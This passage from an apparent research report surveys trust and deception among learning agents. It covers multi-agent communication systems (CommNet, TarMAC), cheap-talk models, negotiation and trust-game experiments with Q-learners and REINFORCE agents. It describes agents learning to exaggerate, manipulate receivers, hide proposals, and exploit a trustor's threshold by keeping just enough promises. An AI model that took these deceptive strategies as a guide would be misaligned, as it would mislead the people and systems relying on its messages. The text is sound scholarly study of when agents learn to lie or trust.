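
CommNet sends every message to every agent. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that most of the vectors the cars transmitted were close to zero, and suggested that agents may stay quiet because no message can be understood when all of them transmit at once. Other researchers then gave agents explicit control over when to communicate. In IC3Net, an extension of CommNet, each agent has a gate that sends its message either to all the others or to none. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe a system by Jiang and Lu in which an agent can start a group with other agents in its field of view and exchange messages with them for a set number of steps.

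Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, let agents choose whom to address. Each message has a value, which carries the content, and a signature, which describes the sort of agent that might need it. Each receiver forms a query that describes what it is looking for. The better a signature matches the query, the more weight the message gets:

weight of message i for receiver j = exp(q_j · k_i / √d) / Σ exp(q_j · k_n / √d), summed over all messages n

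Here q_j is the query, k_i is the signature and d is their length, which is 16 in most of the experiments. If three messages have products q · k of 8, 4 and 0, dividing by √16 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the weights come to 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The receiver multiplies each message's value by its weight and adds the results.

In one test, four agents searched a grid of coloured shapes, two for red, one for green and one for blue. When one agent moved over a blue shape, the agent looking for blue began to give weight to the other's messages, and later reached the spot. Every agent's reward was the share of agents that had reached their goals, so the sender gained by helping.

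| System | What passes between agents | How the messages improve | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIAL | A discrete message | The sender learns from the reward which message pays | What to send |
| DIAL | A real number in training, a bit afterwards | The receiver's error gradient adjusts the sender | What to send |
| CommNet | The average of the others' hidden states | Gradients pass through the average | What to send |
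| IC3Net | As in CommNet, if the sender's gate is open | The gate learns from the reward | When to send |
| TarMAC | Values, weighted by how well signature and query match | Gradients adjust values, signatures and queries | To whom |

Das and colleagues compared TarMAC with five earlier systems on four features of their architecture: whether the agents act on their own after training, whether they can target messages, whether they exchange several rounds of messages before acting, and whether they learn by reinforcement. The comparison did not cover whether the agents have the same goals.

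### Why these agents did not need trust

With a shared reward, a lie that harms the team also harms the liar. In the traffic test, a car is penalized 0.01 × n for its nth step on the road. Suppose a car falsely signals that it is about to enter the junction, and two others brake. The liar avoids its tenth step and the 0.1 penalty for it, but the other two each need a tenth step they would otherwise have avoided, which adds 0.2 in penalties. If each car received only its own penalty, the liar would be 0.1 better off. But every car receives the total for all cars, so the liar ends up 0.1 worse off and learns not to lie. Because the receivers never meet a sender that gains from misleading them, they get no practice in doubting one.

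Passing gradients between agents also assumes that one designer controls both networks. A company is unlikely to let a competitor's training process calculate how each message affects the errors of the company's agent. A rival could use that gradient to mislead the agent, by changing its messages in the opposite direction from the one a teammate would choose. Separate rewards do not remove this problem. If the receiver's error gradient adjusts the sender's messages, the sender learns to send messages that help the receiver, even if its actions serve only itself.

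Team scores, such as the share of levers covered or the share of runs without a collision, can't show whether one agent is exploiting another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the payoffs add up to 2 if both players cooperate, 1 if one exploits the other and 0 if both defect. Exploitation therefore gets a higher team score than mutual defection, even though the exploited player gets −0.5 instead of 0.

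Centralised training removes much of the uncertainty agents would otherwise have about each other. During training, TarMAC uses a critic, a network that estimates how good the agents' joint behaviour is, which reads the hidden states and chosen actions of all agents. Competitors would keep this information private. TarMAC's agents also run copies of one network with the same weights, so the receiver interprets a message with the same network the sender used to write it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues write that fully cooperative agents can be regarded as "pieces of a larger model controlling all agents".

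CommNet's averaging also makes it hard for an agent to tell who contributed what, and a trustor has to remember which partner let it down. TarMAC comes closer to a mechanism for trust because it keeps the senders apart until the receiver has weighted them, but the weights depend on a signature that each sender writes itself. In the example above, the sender with a product of 0 gets 9 per cent of the receiver's attention, but it would get 67 per cent if it changed its signature so that the product rose to 12. A sender in a team learns to do this when its message is useful, whereas a competitor would do it whenever the attention benefited the competitor.

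Foerster and colleagues list cooperative versus competitive settings as one of the main divisions in research on communication, and deliberately choose to study cooperative ones. They concede that centralised training does not suit every real problem, but note that it suits many, such as a group of robots that learn in a simulator. Solving the problem of trust would have helped little with robots that share one owner and one task. Conflict would also have made it much harder for the agents to learn a shared code. When researchers gave self-interested agents a cheap-talk channel in 2018, the agents failed to make use of it, as the next section describes.

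### What the field classifies by

Eight years after DIAL, the field was large enough to need a map. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication*, classify its systems along nine dimensions. In a short conference version, Zhu and colleagues attach a question to each of them, which in plainer words are:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
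| Controlled goals | Should the rewards produce cooperative, competitive or mixed behaviour? |
| Communication constraints | Which practical limits apply? |
| Communicatee type | Which agents can receive messages? |
| Communication policy | When and how do agents open a link? |
| Communicated messages | What information do they share? |
| Message combination | How does a receiver merge several messages? |
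| Inner integration | Where do the merged messages enter its network? |
| Learning methods | How does communication improve? |
| Training schemes | How does training use the agents' experience? |

Neither trust nor honesty is among these dimensions. The nearest is message combination, because some systems give more weight to some senders than to others, but a system can learn such weights from the relevance of messages alone, as TarMAC does. *T2MAC* (2024) introduces a system whose full name includes "Targeted and Trusted" and whose agents rely on "trusted partners" when they choose whom to communicate with. The system addresses the communication wasted by broadcasting and by crude ways of merging messages. Trust here means that a partner's messages are worth having, and it does not cover a partner that gains by sending false ones.

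The survey by Zhu and colleagues also leaves out some of the best evidence of trustworthiness. It covers only explicit messages, separate from the actions that agents take in the environment, and excludes work on emergent language in which agents communicate through visible actions. In the trust game, however, the trustor judges from the trustee's conduct whether to send again.

An earlier version of the survey, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, sorts 32 systems into tables, from which one can count how common the conditions described above were:

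| Condition | Systems out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Tested only with cooperative rewards | 27 |
| Also or only tested with self-interested rewards | 5 |
| Tested with directly conflicting rewards | 1 (IC3Net, also among the 5) |
| Gradients pass from receiver to sender | 22 |
| Training draws on all agents' experience centrally | 26 |
| All agents share one set of network weights | 19 |

In all five systems with self-interested rewards, the agents shared one set of weights, and in three of them (TarMAC, DGN and MAGIC) gradients also passed from receivers to senders. In DGN's test, an agent earned more by attacking another agent than by eating food, but with communication the agents learned to share the food instead. This result is weak evidence about competitors, because training adjusted each agent's messages to the needs of the agents receiving them. Only one of the 32 systems, MADDPG-M, both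 trained its agents separately and passed no gradients between them, but its agents had a common reward, so no system in these tables combined those two conditions with different interests.

IC3Net comes closest to showing something like mistrust. According to Zhu and colleagues, its competing agents communicated only when it benefited them, for example before reaching their target, and opponents eventually learned to stay silent so that others could not exploit what they said. These agents were responding to a conflict of interest, but only as speakers. Listeners did not have to decide whether to believe a claim, because the agents avoided exploitation by staying silent and had no need to lie.

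The classification does cover unreliable messages under communication constraints, where the 2022 version lists limited bandwidth, noisy channels and shared media. But noise is not deliberate, so repetition can correct it. If a channel flips a bit at random 10 per cent of the time, sending the bit three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate to 2.8 per cent. A liar would send the same false bit three times, and repetition may even make matters worse if the receiver takes agreement as a sign of accuracy. Later researchers built filters that learn which senders to ignore, which a section below discusses. A filter that treats a liar as a faulty part can work well if the liar misleads at a steady rate, but it may fail against one that is honest until its messages matter.

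### The older research on trust

By the time of DIAL, other computer scientists had studied trust between agents for more than twenty years. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) traces the idea of trust as a measurable property in computer science to Marsh's 1994 work. Many models followed. Some estimated an agent's reliability from direct experience, some used third-party reports, and others modelled beliefs and motives, like the socio-cognitive theories described earlier. According to *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), the models of Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings combined confidence in a partner with the utility and risk of dealing with it. This is close to the distinction between evaluation trust and decision trust.

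These researchers knew that agents lie. *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) cites a 2001 paper from the fourth Workshop on Deception, Fraud and Trust in Agent Societies and a 2004 paper on filtering out unfair ratings. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) cites 2003 work on detecting deception in reputation management. Multi-agent research as a whole therefore did not ignore trust or deception.

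A more serious objection is that such models treat a trustee's behaviour as fixed. This is true of the plain beta score. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor relaxes the assumption, but the formula still doesn't account for a trustee that changes its behaviour because of the score, as a learning trustee has good reason to do.

By 2015, according to *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems*, most research on trust between agents had gone into making estimates of trustworthiness more accurate. Greater accuracy would not help against a trustee that learns the trustor's threshold and exploits it. Suppose the trustor sends its unit whenever the beta score is at least two thirds, the break-even point when a trustee promises to return half of a tripled transfer. An honest trustee earns 1.5 units a round. A trustee that learns the threshold can build up a good record and then keep about two promises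 in three, which is just enough to hold its score there. It then earns 1.5 units in two rounds and 3 in the third, an average of 2. The trustor gets back an average of 1 unit, so it gains nothing from trusting, even though it correctly estimates that the trustee keeps two thirds of its promises. The trustor would have to change its rule, for instance by demanding a higher score, and the trustee would then adapt to the new threshold.

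### How far the charge of neglect holds

Deep MARL researchers neglected trust in their work on communication, largely because they were solving a different problem. They have begun to see the limits of that choice. Zhu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that communication research should include non-cooperative settings and agents of different kinds. Agents would then have a reason to lie and partners unlike themselves, although the recommendation does not mention trust. In 2026, Maisonhaute and colleagues still described targeted communication as choosing what to send, to whom and when, in order to scale to more agents and avoid unnecessary messages.

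Research on trust itself has increased, but much of it concerns other relationships. Frattolillo and colleagues wrote about teams of humans and AI, and Mirsky and colleagues (2026) about human-agent systems. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* is more relevant to rival agents. It criticises the well-known reputation systems for pooling third-party reports when what matters in a strategic partnership is how trust develops between the two partners. That criticism applies to the older trust research, so the gap existed there as well as in deep learning.

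The two studies that supplied the most careful measure in the previous section did not involve competing learners either. Perret and colleagues used an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, and Chen's language models shared a goal with their teammates. The criticism therefore applies specifically when both agents learn, each for its own reward, and one can gain by making the other believe something false. Researchers had studied learning, communication and deception for decades, but seldom all three in one experiment.

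## When do agents with different interests learn to believe each other's messages?

Economists worked out how much agents with different interests can tell each other long before anyone trained such agents. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender with information a receiver needs, when the two prefer somewhat different responses to it. The model makes exact predictions, so researchers can use it to check whether learning agents communicate as much as their interests allow.

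### How much a biased sender can say

In the standard example, the sender sees a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message. The receiver can't see x. It hears the message and chooses an action y. The receiver wants y to equal x, while the sender wants y to equal x + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the distance from its own target:

receiver's loss = (y − x)²

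sender's loss = (y − x − b)²

The sender, whose messages are cheap talk, is like a department head who knows what a project will cost and always wants slightly more than that from the finance office.

Suppose b is 0.1 and the receiver at first believes any number it hears. A sender that sees 0.3 wants the action 0.4, so it reports 0.4. Once the receiver learns to subtract 0.1, the sender has to report 0.5 to get the same action, and the receiver then has to subtract 0.2. Exact reports therefore can't last under these conditions.

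Vague reports can. Let the sender say "low" when x is below some cut t and "high" when it is above. A receiver that knows this does best by choosing the middle of the interval, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". A sender exactly at the cut must have no preference between the two messages, since otherwise senders just to one side of it would switch. Its target, t + b, therefore has to lie halfway between the two actions:

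t + b = ½ · [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.1, the cut is 0.3 and the actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees 0.3 prefers an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so it is indifferent. A sender that sees 0.2 prefers 0.3. It would benefit from exaggerating slightly, but saying "high" would lead to 0.65, which is farther from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it says "low".

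Without any information, the receiver would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or 0.083, on average. These two messages reduce its average loss by 63 per cent, to 0.031.

As b grows, the cut moves down, and at b = 0.25 it reaches 0. There is then no "low" interval left, and the sender says "high" whatever it sees. Smaller biases leave room for more messages. Applying the same condition at every cut makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, so N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for advice from language models, lists the exact intervals for several biases. The last column below follows from the lengths of the intervals:

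| Bias | Most messages possible | Cuts between them | Share of the receiver's loss they remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 63% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

### Babbling

The babbling equilibrium that Farrell and Rabin described also exists for any bias. In it, the sender sends random messages, and the receiver ignores them and always chooses 0.5. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning counterpart as "a channel the agents ignore".

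Babbling is one of several equilibria when the bias is below 0.25, and the only one when the bias is 0.25 or above. Summaries often omit this threshold. For example, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) states that classical theory predicts only babbling when incentives diverge, but incentives also diverge at a bias of 0.1, where other equilibria exist.

An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither agent would change its strategy on its own. Two agents that start with random messages might never reach an informative equilibrium, even if their interests are fairly similar. The lack of informative messages between two trained agents is therefore poor evidence that their interests were too different for them to communicate.

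### Negotiators that made no use of cheap talk

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own private value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. The agents took turns either accepting the other's last proposal or making a new one. Both got nothing if they ran out of turns, or if one accepted a proposal that asked for more items than the pool held. The researchers varied the limit at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a known limit the first agent could stall until its last move and then make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept to get anything.

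The agents could communicate through two channels. The proposal channel showed each agent what the other was proposing, and a proposal was binding because it became the division if the other agent accepted it. The "linguistic" channel carried strings of up to six symbols from a set of 11. These symbols had no meaning at the start and were not binding. When the proposal channel was closed, agents had to accept or refuse offers they couldn't see.

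Selfish agents received the value of their own items, while prosocial agents both received the sum of the two values. Each agent learned separately by REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely if the reward that followed was above a running average, and less likely if it was below. One training run took 64 million games. The table gives the pair's total reward as a share of the highest total possible, averaged over 20 runs:

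| | No channel | Cheap talk only | Proposals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial agents | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Cheap talk did not help the selfish agents, whose messages were mostly one repeated symbol. Cao and colleagues trained a probe to predict the agents' private values from the messages. For selfish pairs, it got 21 per cent of the first agent's values right and 25 per cent of the second's, compared with 20 per cent for a probe given no information. For prosocial pairs, it got 26 and 81 per cent right. In these pairs, the second agent reported what it valued, and the first compared this with its own values and worked out the best division.

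The selfish agents did negotiate when they could see each other's proposals, and both got less than they first asked for. This required little trust, because neither could go back on a proposal the other had accepted.

As with team scores, the total reward can hide one agent's exploitation of the other. In one game from Cao and colleagues, the pool held 5, 5 and 1 items of the three types. The first agent valued them at 8, 7 and 1 each, and the second at 8, 3 and 2. The best division is worth 77 in total, but if the first agent took everything, the total would still be 76 and the second agent would get nothing. The selfish agents with cheap talk did something like this. One or the other took all the items, apparently at random, which looks like a fair split when averaged over many games.

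One result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that cheap talk was useless to selfish agents. When Cao and colleagues always allowed the full 10 turns, selfish agents with cheap talk reached 0.74 of the possible total and finished in 4.3 turns, compared with 0.23 and 7.9 turns for those with no channel. The messages may have helped the agents agree more often without revealing anything about their values.

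Cao and colleagues suspected that the selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so neither could punish the other for a message that didn't match its hidden proposal. They also saw their result as consistent with Crawford and Sobel's model, which they took to predict no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That is correct when the divergence is large enough, but the negotiation game has no single bias to compare with the model's threshold of 0.25, so we can't tell from the theory which side of it these agents were on.

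Cao and colleagues also trained one agent to negotiate with a community of ten, of which one or five were prosocial, and then tested it on the prosocial ones. With one prosocial agent in the community and only proposals visible, a selfish agent that moved first got 81% of the most it could have earned. When each partner had an identifying label, it got 96%, because it had learned to tell which partner was generous and took more from that partner.

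### Communication in proportion to shared interest

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* mentions similar negative results for plain cheap talk among self-interested agents in social dilemmas. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) also describe the machine-learning evidence on conflicting interests as mostly negative, but name Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) as an important exception.

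Noukhovitch and colleagues study a communication game on a circle. The sender sees its own target, an angle. The receiver's target lies b degrees further round, but the receiver sees only the sender's message before choosing an angle as its action. Each agent's loss is the angle between this action and its own target. At b = 0 the agents have the same target. At b = 180 their losses always add up to 180 degrees, so one agent can reduce its loss only by increasing the other's. If the receiver guesses at random, each agent's average loss is 90 degrees, so an average clearly below 90 for either agent means that the message conveyed information.

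The sender learned by REINFORCE, and the receiver by backpropagation from its own error. The researchers did not let the receiver's error adjust the sender's network, because they considered that an unfair advantage between competitors. For each of seven biases from 0 to 180 degrees, they tried 100 combinations of learning rate, network size and other settings, ran each five times, and reported the best. The agents' combined loss rose steadily with the bias, and by 120 degrees information flow was erratic and negligible. So the agents communicated across a wide range of partial conflict, but less as the conflict grew, much as Crawford and Sobel's theory would suggest. The best of 100 settings shows that agents can learn to communicate under partial conflict, but it is weak evidence of how often they would with settings picked in advance.

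Noukhovitch and colleagues also found that the agents' combined loss can be low even when only one of them benefits. When messages were continuous numbers instead of discrete symbols, receivers whose interests strongly opposed the senders' located their own targets almost perfectly, while the senders did worse than they would have without sending messages. The researchers therefore call an exchange communication only if both agents benefit, and manipulation otherwise.

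They then went back to the negotiation game. Although they consulted the original team, they couldn't reproduce the even split that selfish agents had reached with cheap talk. In their version the first agent dominated, with or without the channel. To see whether the agents merely found language too hard to learn, they replaced the strings of symbols with three switches that let an agent show or hide each part of its proposal. The second agent tended to show its proposals, while the first hid everything. Hiding benefited the first agent, which took most of the reward when the agents shared no information and would have lost some of it if its proposals had been visible.

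To address this, they made a small change to the rule for ending the game. Previously, an agent could end it by accepting an offer it might not have seen. Now the game ended only when an agent made a proposal identical to the other's last one. Without communication, both agents then did equally badly. Cheap talk raised the average reward of both, although their behaviour remained unsteady and their total reward low.

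The agents still played each game as a single encounter, so selfish agents can use cheap talk without repetition, which Cao and colleagues had suspected might be necessary. But the new rule also aligned the two agents' interests more closely, because both got nothing unless they arrived at the same division. The result is therefore good evidence that selfish agents talk when both gain by it, but weaker evidence that they can do so when their interests conflict as much as in the original game.

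### Learners in the original model

No one has worked out the equilibria of the circle game, so we can't tell whether its agents communicated as much as they could have. Condorelli and Furlan therefore returned to Crawford and Sobel's game. They let x take six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and gave the sender six messages and the receiver 11 actions. Both agents were Q-learners with separate tables and a discount factor of 0. Neither remembered earlier rounds, so neither could reward honesty or punish a lie. The agents chose at random at first, somewhat favoring options with higher rewards, and the randomness gradually fell to zero during training. Condorelli and Furlan tried 101 biases between 0 and 0.5 and ran 1,000 simulations for each. Most pairs settled within a million rounds.

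The steps change the thresholds slightly. Exact honesty is now stable up to a bias of 0.1, because a sender can exaggerate only by a whole step of 0.2, which would bring the answer no closer to its target. The sender can convey some information up to a bias of 0.3. If it reports only whether the value is 0, the receiver answers with 0 or with 0.6, the average of the other five values. A sender that sees 0 prefers the answer 0 as long as its target is below 0.3.

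All the simulations in this set-up settled, most of them in an equilibrium. In the rest, an agent could have gained at most about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best reply. With biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the pairs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. With smaller biases, their messages were less informative than they could have been. They reported x exactly only when the bias was close to 0, and at a bias of about 0.05 their messages were only as informative as the theory allows at a bias just above 0.1. The pairs came closer to the best equilibrium when the randomness faded more slowly.

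The pattern held when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of values, messages and actions, and when they used other loss functions. It failed in one case, when low values of x were more likely than high ones. The receiver then earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, while the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect that ties between equally good actions are the cause. If the result is not an artefact of that kind, a simple learner can come to believe a sender it would do better to ignore, even after a very large number of rounds.

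### A language that never settles

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, kept the Q-learning sender but paired it with a receiver that always gives the best reply to the sender's current policy. They have in mind an online platform whose users work out what its recommendations mean faster than the platform changes them. This kind of receiver simplifies the mathematics enough that they could prove several results that Condorelli and Furlan could only simulate.

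When the agents' interests coincide, babbling is unstable. Suppose a sender uses one message slightly more often when it sees 0.9. The receiver then moves its reply to that message slightly towards 0.9. This helps the sender when it sees 0.9 and hurts it when it sees 0.1, so it learns to use the message more in the first case and less in the second, and the message acquires a meaning. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, with 21 possible values of x. In every one, the agents ended up with at least 98 per cent of the benefit that perfect information would bring, but never all of it.

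Calvano and colleagues prove that a biased sender's policy can't converge to any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria unless the bias is tiny. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender lumped the highest values together under one or a few messages and kept changing which messages it used for lower values. When the sender sees one value, it gains by using the message for the next value up, and the receiver then lowers its reply to that message. Eventually the sender drops one of the messages almost completely. Because the receiver now hears that message only by accident, it goes back to answering it with something near 0.5. The sender then gains by using the message for values near the middle, and the cycle starts again.

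Although the code kept shifting, the messages for lower values revealed nearly everything at any given moment in these simulations, and both agents did better on average than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria.

It isn't clear why Condorelli and Furlan's pairs settled and Calvano and colleagues' did not. Condorelli and Furlan's agents eventually stopped exploring, while Calvano and colleagues' sender always kept a small amount of randomness. The studies also differed in the number of possible values and in how the receiver worked. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver had to learn from its own rewards, while Calvano and colleagues' receiver knew what each message currently meant. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver that lagged behind the sender would get less information. Two competing learners could easily be in that position, so the favourable result may not carry over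 to them.

### Why the results differ

Whether agents learn to believe each other depends largely on who gains from communication. In Crawford and Sobel's game with a uniform x, when the receiver replies optimally, the sender's expected loss is always exactly b² more than the receiver's. Better information therefore helps both agents equally, and before the sender sees x, both want the messages to be as informative as possible. Their interests conflict only afterwards, when the sender must choose what to say about a particular value. In the negotiation game, by contrast, an agent that reveals what it wants may get a worse deal, and an agent that already takes nearly everything has nothing to gain from communicating. Condorelli and Furlan acknowledge that they study the easier case, and leave open what happens when some equilibria favour the sender and others the receiver.

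The learning problem is also much harder in negotiation. A sender with six possible messages and six values of x has 36 table entries to learn. The negotiators could send about 1.8 million messages, each a string of six symbols from a set of 11, and they had to learn what to propose and when to accept at the same time. This difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since the first agent still hid its proposals when Noukhovitch and colleagues gave it three simple switches.

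The studies also differ in what they measure. Cao and colleagues looked mainly at joint reward, which has the drawback described above. Condorelli and Furlan measured each agent's reward and the mutual information between x and the message. But a message can carry information about x without affecting the receiver's choice. Calvano and colleagues give the example of a sender that uses one message for both 0 and 1, and another for all the values in between. The message reveals something about x, but the average of x is 0.5 in both cases, so the receiver chooses 0.5 either way.

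### Does believing a vague message amount to trust?

A receiver in the two-message equilibrium relies on the sender and could be harmed by doing so. If the sender said "low" when x was 0.9, the receiver would choose 0.15 and lose 0.56. This is trust in the broad sense, but it doesn't require the sender to be honest. The receiver only needs to be right about what the sender wants. A sender that sees 0.9 wants an action of 1, so it would hurt itself by saying "low", whereas the trustee in the trust game earns more by betraying the trustor.

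Condorelli and Furlan's receiver has only its Q-table, which contains no entry for the sender's bias. An experimenter could demonstrate this by raising the bias from 0.1 to 0.4 after training and leaving the receiver as it was. The sender would now say "high" for every value of x, and the receiver would keep answering 0.65. Its average loss would be 0.106, more than the 0.083 it would lose by ignoring the messages. A receiver that took the sender's interests into account would ignore the messages as soon as it learned of the change, whereas the Q-learner would do so only after a period of higher losses.

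Trust in a fuller sense would matter for the messages that the agents can't exchange in equilibrium. With a bias of 0.1 in the original game, the average losses are:

| What happens | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver ignores all messages | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| Sender says "low" or "high", receiver believes it | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| Sender reports x exactly, receiver believes it | 0.010 | 0 |
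| Sender adds 0.1 to x, receiver believes it (x up to 0.9) | 0 | 0.010 |

The sender and receiver would both be better off with exact, honest reports than with vague ones, but if the receiver believes the sender, the sender does even better by exaggerating. As in the trust game, believing an exact report leaves the receiver open to exploitation. A selfish sender will exploit that trust in a single encounter, so the two have to make do with vague reports of "low" and "high".

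*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* uses "credulity" to describe receivers that know the sender's incentives and still give its messages more weight than equilibrium warrants. This is a mistake when the sender is selfish, but an exact report can work only if the receiver is at least this credulous. It is somewhat unclear how credulous people are. Condorelli and Furlan write that people communicate slightly less than the most informative equilibrium allows, but one of the two papers they cite for this, by Cai and Wang, is titled *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*.

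The sender would need a reason to give up the small gain from exaggerating. Condorelli and Furlan's agents could have none, because their discount factor was 0, meaning they gave no weight to future rewards. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that the outcome would differ if the sender gave future rewards some weight and the receiver were patient. The receiver could then penalise the sender for messages it disliked, and might eventually teach it to report as the receiver wants.

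## Can trust emerge from reward alone when agents meet repeatedly?

A trustee that will meet the same trustor again can lose future transfers by cheating now. This may give even a selfish agent an incentive to cooperate without a contract or built-in kindness. The strength of this incentive depends on how the trustor reacts to betrayal and how much the trustee values later rounds.

### When keeping faith pays

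Suppose the trustor sends its 1 unit every round, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee is supposed to return half. If the trustor stops sending for good after one betrayal, the trustee can earn 1.5 in every round by keeping faith, or 3 once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor γ, the steady income is worth

1.5 + 1.5γ + 1.5γ² + … = 1.5 / (1 − γ)

This is at least 3 if γ is at least 0.5. More generally, a trustee expected to return a share ω of what it holds needs a γ of at least ω. The multiplier cancels out because it scales the income from honesty and the gain from betrayal equally.

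Most trustors would forgive eventually, and forgiveness weakens the threat. By betraying, the trustee gains an extra 1.5 at once and loses 1.5 in each round in which the trustor then withholds its money. If the trustor withholds for k rounds, keeping faith pays only if γ + γ² + … + γᵏ is at least 1:

| Rounds without a transfer after a betrayal | Lowest γ at which keeping faith pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
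| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| All later rounds | 0.50 |

All this assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. A selfish trustee betrays in a known last round, so the trustor withholds its money there. That removes the trustee's reason to be honest in the round before, and so on back to the start. People seem to respond to a known ending. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues cites experiments by Engle-Warnick and Slonim in which experienced players trusted much less when the game had a definite end. The argument doesn't apply to a Q-learner whose state contains only the last round's moves, because it can't distinguish the final round from the others.

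### Why agents may not find it

When the trustee is patient, trust is an equilibrium, but so is mistrust. If the trustor never sends and the trustee would always keep everything, neither can gain by changing alone, however patient they are. Trust also depends on the threat that the trustor will withhold after a betrayal, and the agents have to learn this threat. A trustor that starts by acting at random does not withhold more often after a betrayal than after a fair return, so at first betrayal does not reduce what the trustee can expect to receive later.

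Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, show that an equilibrium can exist without agents playing it. Their two Q-learners play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and remember one round. Each has 16 possible strategies, but only three form an equilibrium when both agents use the same one. "Always defect" is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. "Grim trigger" cooperates only after a round in which both cooperated. "Win-stay, lose-shift" also cooperates after a round in which both defected, so a betrayal leads to one round of punishment before cooperation resumes.

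These agents never stop exploring, so they keep moving between strategies, and Meylahn and Schäfer ask where they spend most of their time. They reason that an equilibrium is fragile if a little bad luck can reverse the order of two entries in a Q-table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the beginning of this report, with very little exploration, an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 0.5. An agent that betrays a win-stay, lose-shift partner gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in the next round, which is discounted by γ, for a net loss of γ − 0.5. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when γ is at least 0.5, but for every γ below 1, an agent loses less by deviating from cooperation than by deviating from defection. By this reasoning, the agents will mostly defect no matter how patient they are.

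Other payoffs favour cooperation. If the payoffs are 0.9 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, and agents explore 10 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that cooperation dominates once γ exceeds about 0.31. Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. Its predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.95, on a scale where perfect predictions score 1 and constant ones score at most 0.5. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared, although the condition γ ≥ 0.5 for the trust game relies on an equally unforgiving trustor.

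### Two learners in the trust game

In *Decoding trust*, Zheng and colleagues had two Q-learners take turns as trustor and trustee. Each agent has a separate Q-table for each role. As trustor, it either trusts (T) by sending its whole endowment of 1, or does not (N). As trustee, it either reciprocates (R) by returning half of the tripled amount, or betrays (B) by keeping everything. It makes this choice even when it receives nothing. The state consists of both agents' last moves, so each table has four rows and two columns, and everything an agent has learned fits into 16 numbers. An agent's choices in the two roles give four strategies:

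| Strategy | As trustor | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| TR | Sends | Returns half |
| TB | Sends | Keeps everything |
| NR | Sends nothing | Returns half of whatever arrives |
| NB | Sends nothing | Keeps whatever arrives |

The researchers varied the learning rate α and the discount factor γ from 0 to 1 and ran each game for 100 million rounds. TR accounted for more than 60 per cent of the agents' strategies only when α was low and γ was high. TB was rare everywhere, so agents that trusted were also trustworthy. Agents that did not trust chose R and B about equally often, but their choice of R is poor evidence of trustworthiness, because returning half of nothing does not reduce an agent's reward.

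With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the agents first learned to distrust each other. They began by using each strategy about a quarter of the time, so trustees honoured only about half of the transfers. Trustors lost money and began to withhold it, while trustees learned that they earned 3 by betraying a trustor and only 1.5 by honouring a transfer. Both strategies without trust became more common for roughly the first 100 rounds. This was mistrust in the strict sense, because the trustors had lost money to trustees that betrayed them.

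Betrayal then earned trustees little, because trustors sent hardly any money. Trustees that had betrayed and received nothing began to prefer R, but they soon switched back, and trustors still preferred to withhold money regardless of what had happened in the last round. Trustees learned only later that transfers tended to follow R and not B. Trustors responded after a delay, and from then on each agent's choice made the other's more profitable. After about a million rounds, trustees reciprocated in every state, and trustors sent money only if the trustee had chosen R in the last round.

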